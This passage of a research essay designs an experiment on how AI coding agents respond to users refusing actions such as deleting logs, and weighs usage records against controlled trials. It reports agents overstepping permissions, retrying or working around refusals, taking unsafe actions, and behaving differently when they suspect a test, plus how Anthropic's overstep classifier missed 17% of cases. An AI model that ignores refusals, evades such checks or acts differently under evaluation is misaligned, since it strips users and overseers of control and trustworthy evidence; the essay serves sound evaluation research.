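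Researchers have to publish the rates as well as the differences, because the formula alone makes agent E look like A, although E behaves better than any of the others. The refusal has almost no effect on E because it doesn't delete logs without approval anyway.

The remaining replies help interpret the results. If an agent returns to the logs as often after a "no" as after the temporary lock, it is treating the refusal as an obstacle that may have cleared. If "No, I need them for an audit" protects the second folder's logs better than a bare "no", the agent has probably learned from the reason how far the refusal extends. The "yes" group repeats DelegationBench's check that the agent acts once it has approval.

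None of these patterns shows whether uncertainty caused the question. C might have asked because of a rule and then made good use of the answer. The researcher could connect the two experiments by also measuring how much the agent's choices vary before and after the reply. If the agent was uncertain and took the answer as information, its choices about the logs should go from an even split to almost always keeping them.

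### Why records of real use aren't enough

Companies could look up what agents did after people refused in their existing records of millions of permission decisions. This would cost much less than an experiment, but the refusals are not a random sample. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and what they refuse is likely to depend on the action. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow deletions, and 67.3% said the same of actions that didn't fit the task. In the same survey, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, so many acceptances may not reflect any judgement about the action.

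Suppose the records show that agents repeat an approved action later in 60% of sessions and a refused one in 20%. Even an agent that ignored every refusal could produce these figures, because people mostly approve routine edits, which agents make constantly, and refuse unusual actions, which seldom come up twice. The bias could also run the other way and hide a real effect of refusals, if agents attempt unusual actions when they are stuck and keep trying because they are still stuck.

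Statistical methods can sometimes correct for this. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) contrasts estimating from recorded decisions what would have happened with running the agent again and observing it. Estimation needs cases where people gave different answers in otherwise similar situations, and a record of what influenced their answers. People rarely explain a refusal, and for some actions almost everyone gives the same answer. The 93% figure is also for prompts raised by the software, and users may respond quite differently to questions the model writes.

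Useful examples are also rare. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of Claude overstepping to test its classifier on. They came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

An experiment can have the same weakness as the records if it doesn't compare like with like. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents took an unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when no rule in the prompt opposed it and in 12.9% when one did. But the study never ran the same scenario with and without its rule, and some of the actions were ones that models tend to avoid anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the difference the rules caused. Records of real use are better as a source of realistic scenarios that researchers can copy and randomise.

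### Threats to the second experiment

An agent may suspect that it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks for robots, the models' written reasoning suggested this in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model acted step by step and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested suspicion and 39% of the others. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that suspicion can also make behavior worse, because a model may think its actions have no real consequences.

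Copying the session helps control for the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, since every group has the same history and therefore the same level of suspicion when the reply arrives. But a strange reply could raise suspicion in one group, and a suspicious agent might respond more strongly to refusals than it would in real use. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal this suspicion, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, which is the subject of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Using real folders donated by volunteers and tasks that take many steps would probably reduce the suspicion.

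The wording of each reply could also determine the result. The agent that took "no" to mean "stop asking" would count as disobedient in this experiment, though it might have obeyed "No, leave them there." Researchers should therefore write perhaps ten versions of each reply and check that the results don't depend on one or two of them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that a refusal name who refused and state that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. That advice is worth testing on refusals from people.

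It may also be unclear whether a "no" rejects one action or a whole approach, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make this explicit. Before the experiment, a group of people could read each exchange and judge which later actions the refusal covers. Otherwise, whether agent B looks obedient or evasive would depend on the researcher's own idea of a "similar action".

Scorers should rely on the agent's commands and the state of the files, and they should not know which reply the agent received. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see Claude's own messages, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. It still let through 17% of the 52 real cases, mostly because it misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. Checking whether a file still exists is much easier than judging consent, so the main measures should be checks of that kind.

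If a "no" from the simulated user leads some agents to end the task early, they never reach the second folder, and the agents that do are a selected group. The researcher should count every run in the group it was assigned to, and have the simulated user request the later tasks separately so that each agent gets the same opportunities.

The experiment also covers only cases where the agent asked, so it can't show how the agent would respond to uninvited objections, which are the most common kind for coding agents. Comparing agents is also difficult. An agent that asks about everything will include many actions it was unlikely to take, while one that rarely asks may do so only when it is strongly inclined to act, so the two will act at different rates after a neutral reply, even without a refusal. Researchers could compare the agents on scenarios where both asked, and publish how often each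 agent asked.

To estimate the average effect of a refusal, researchers need to copy the session at every confirmation request, or at a random sample of them. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), a language model instead chooses the turn at which a different reply from the user is most likely to change what the agent does. That method finds failures efficiently, but it would exaggerate the average effect of a refusal.
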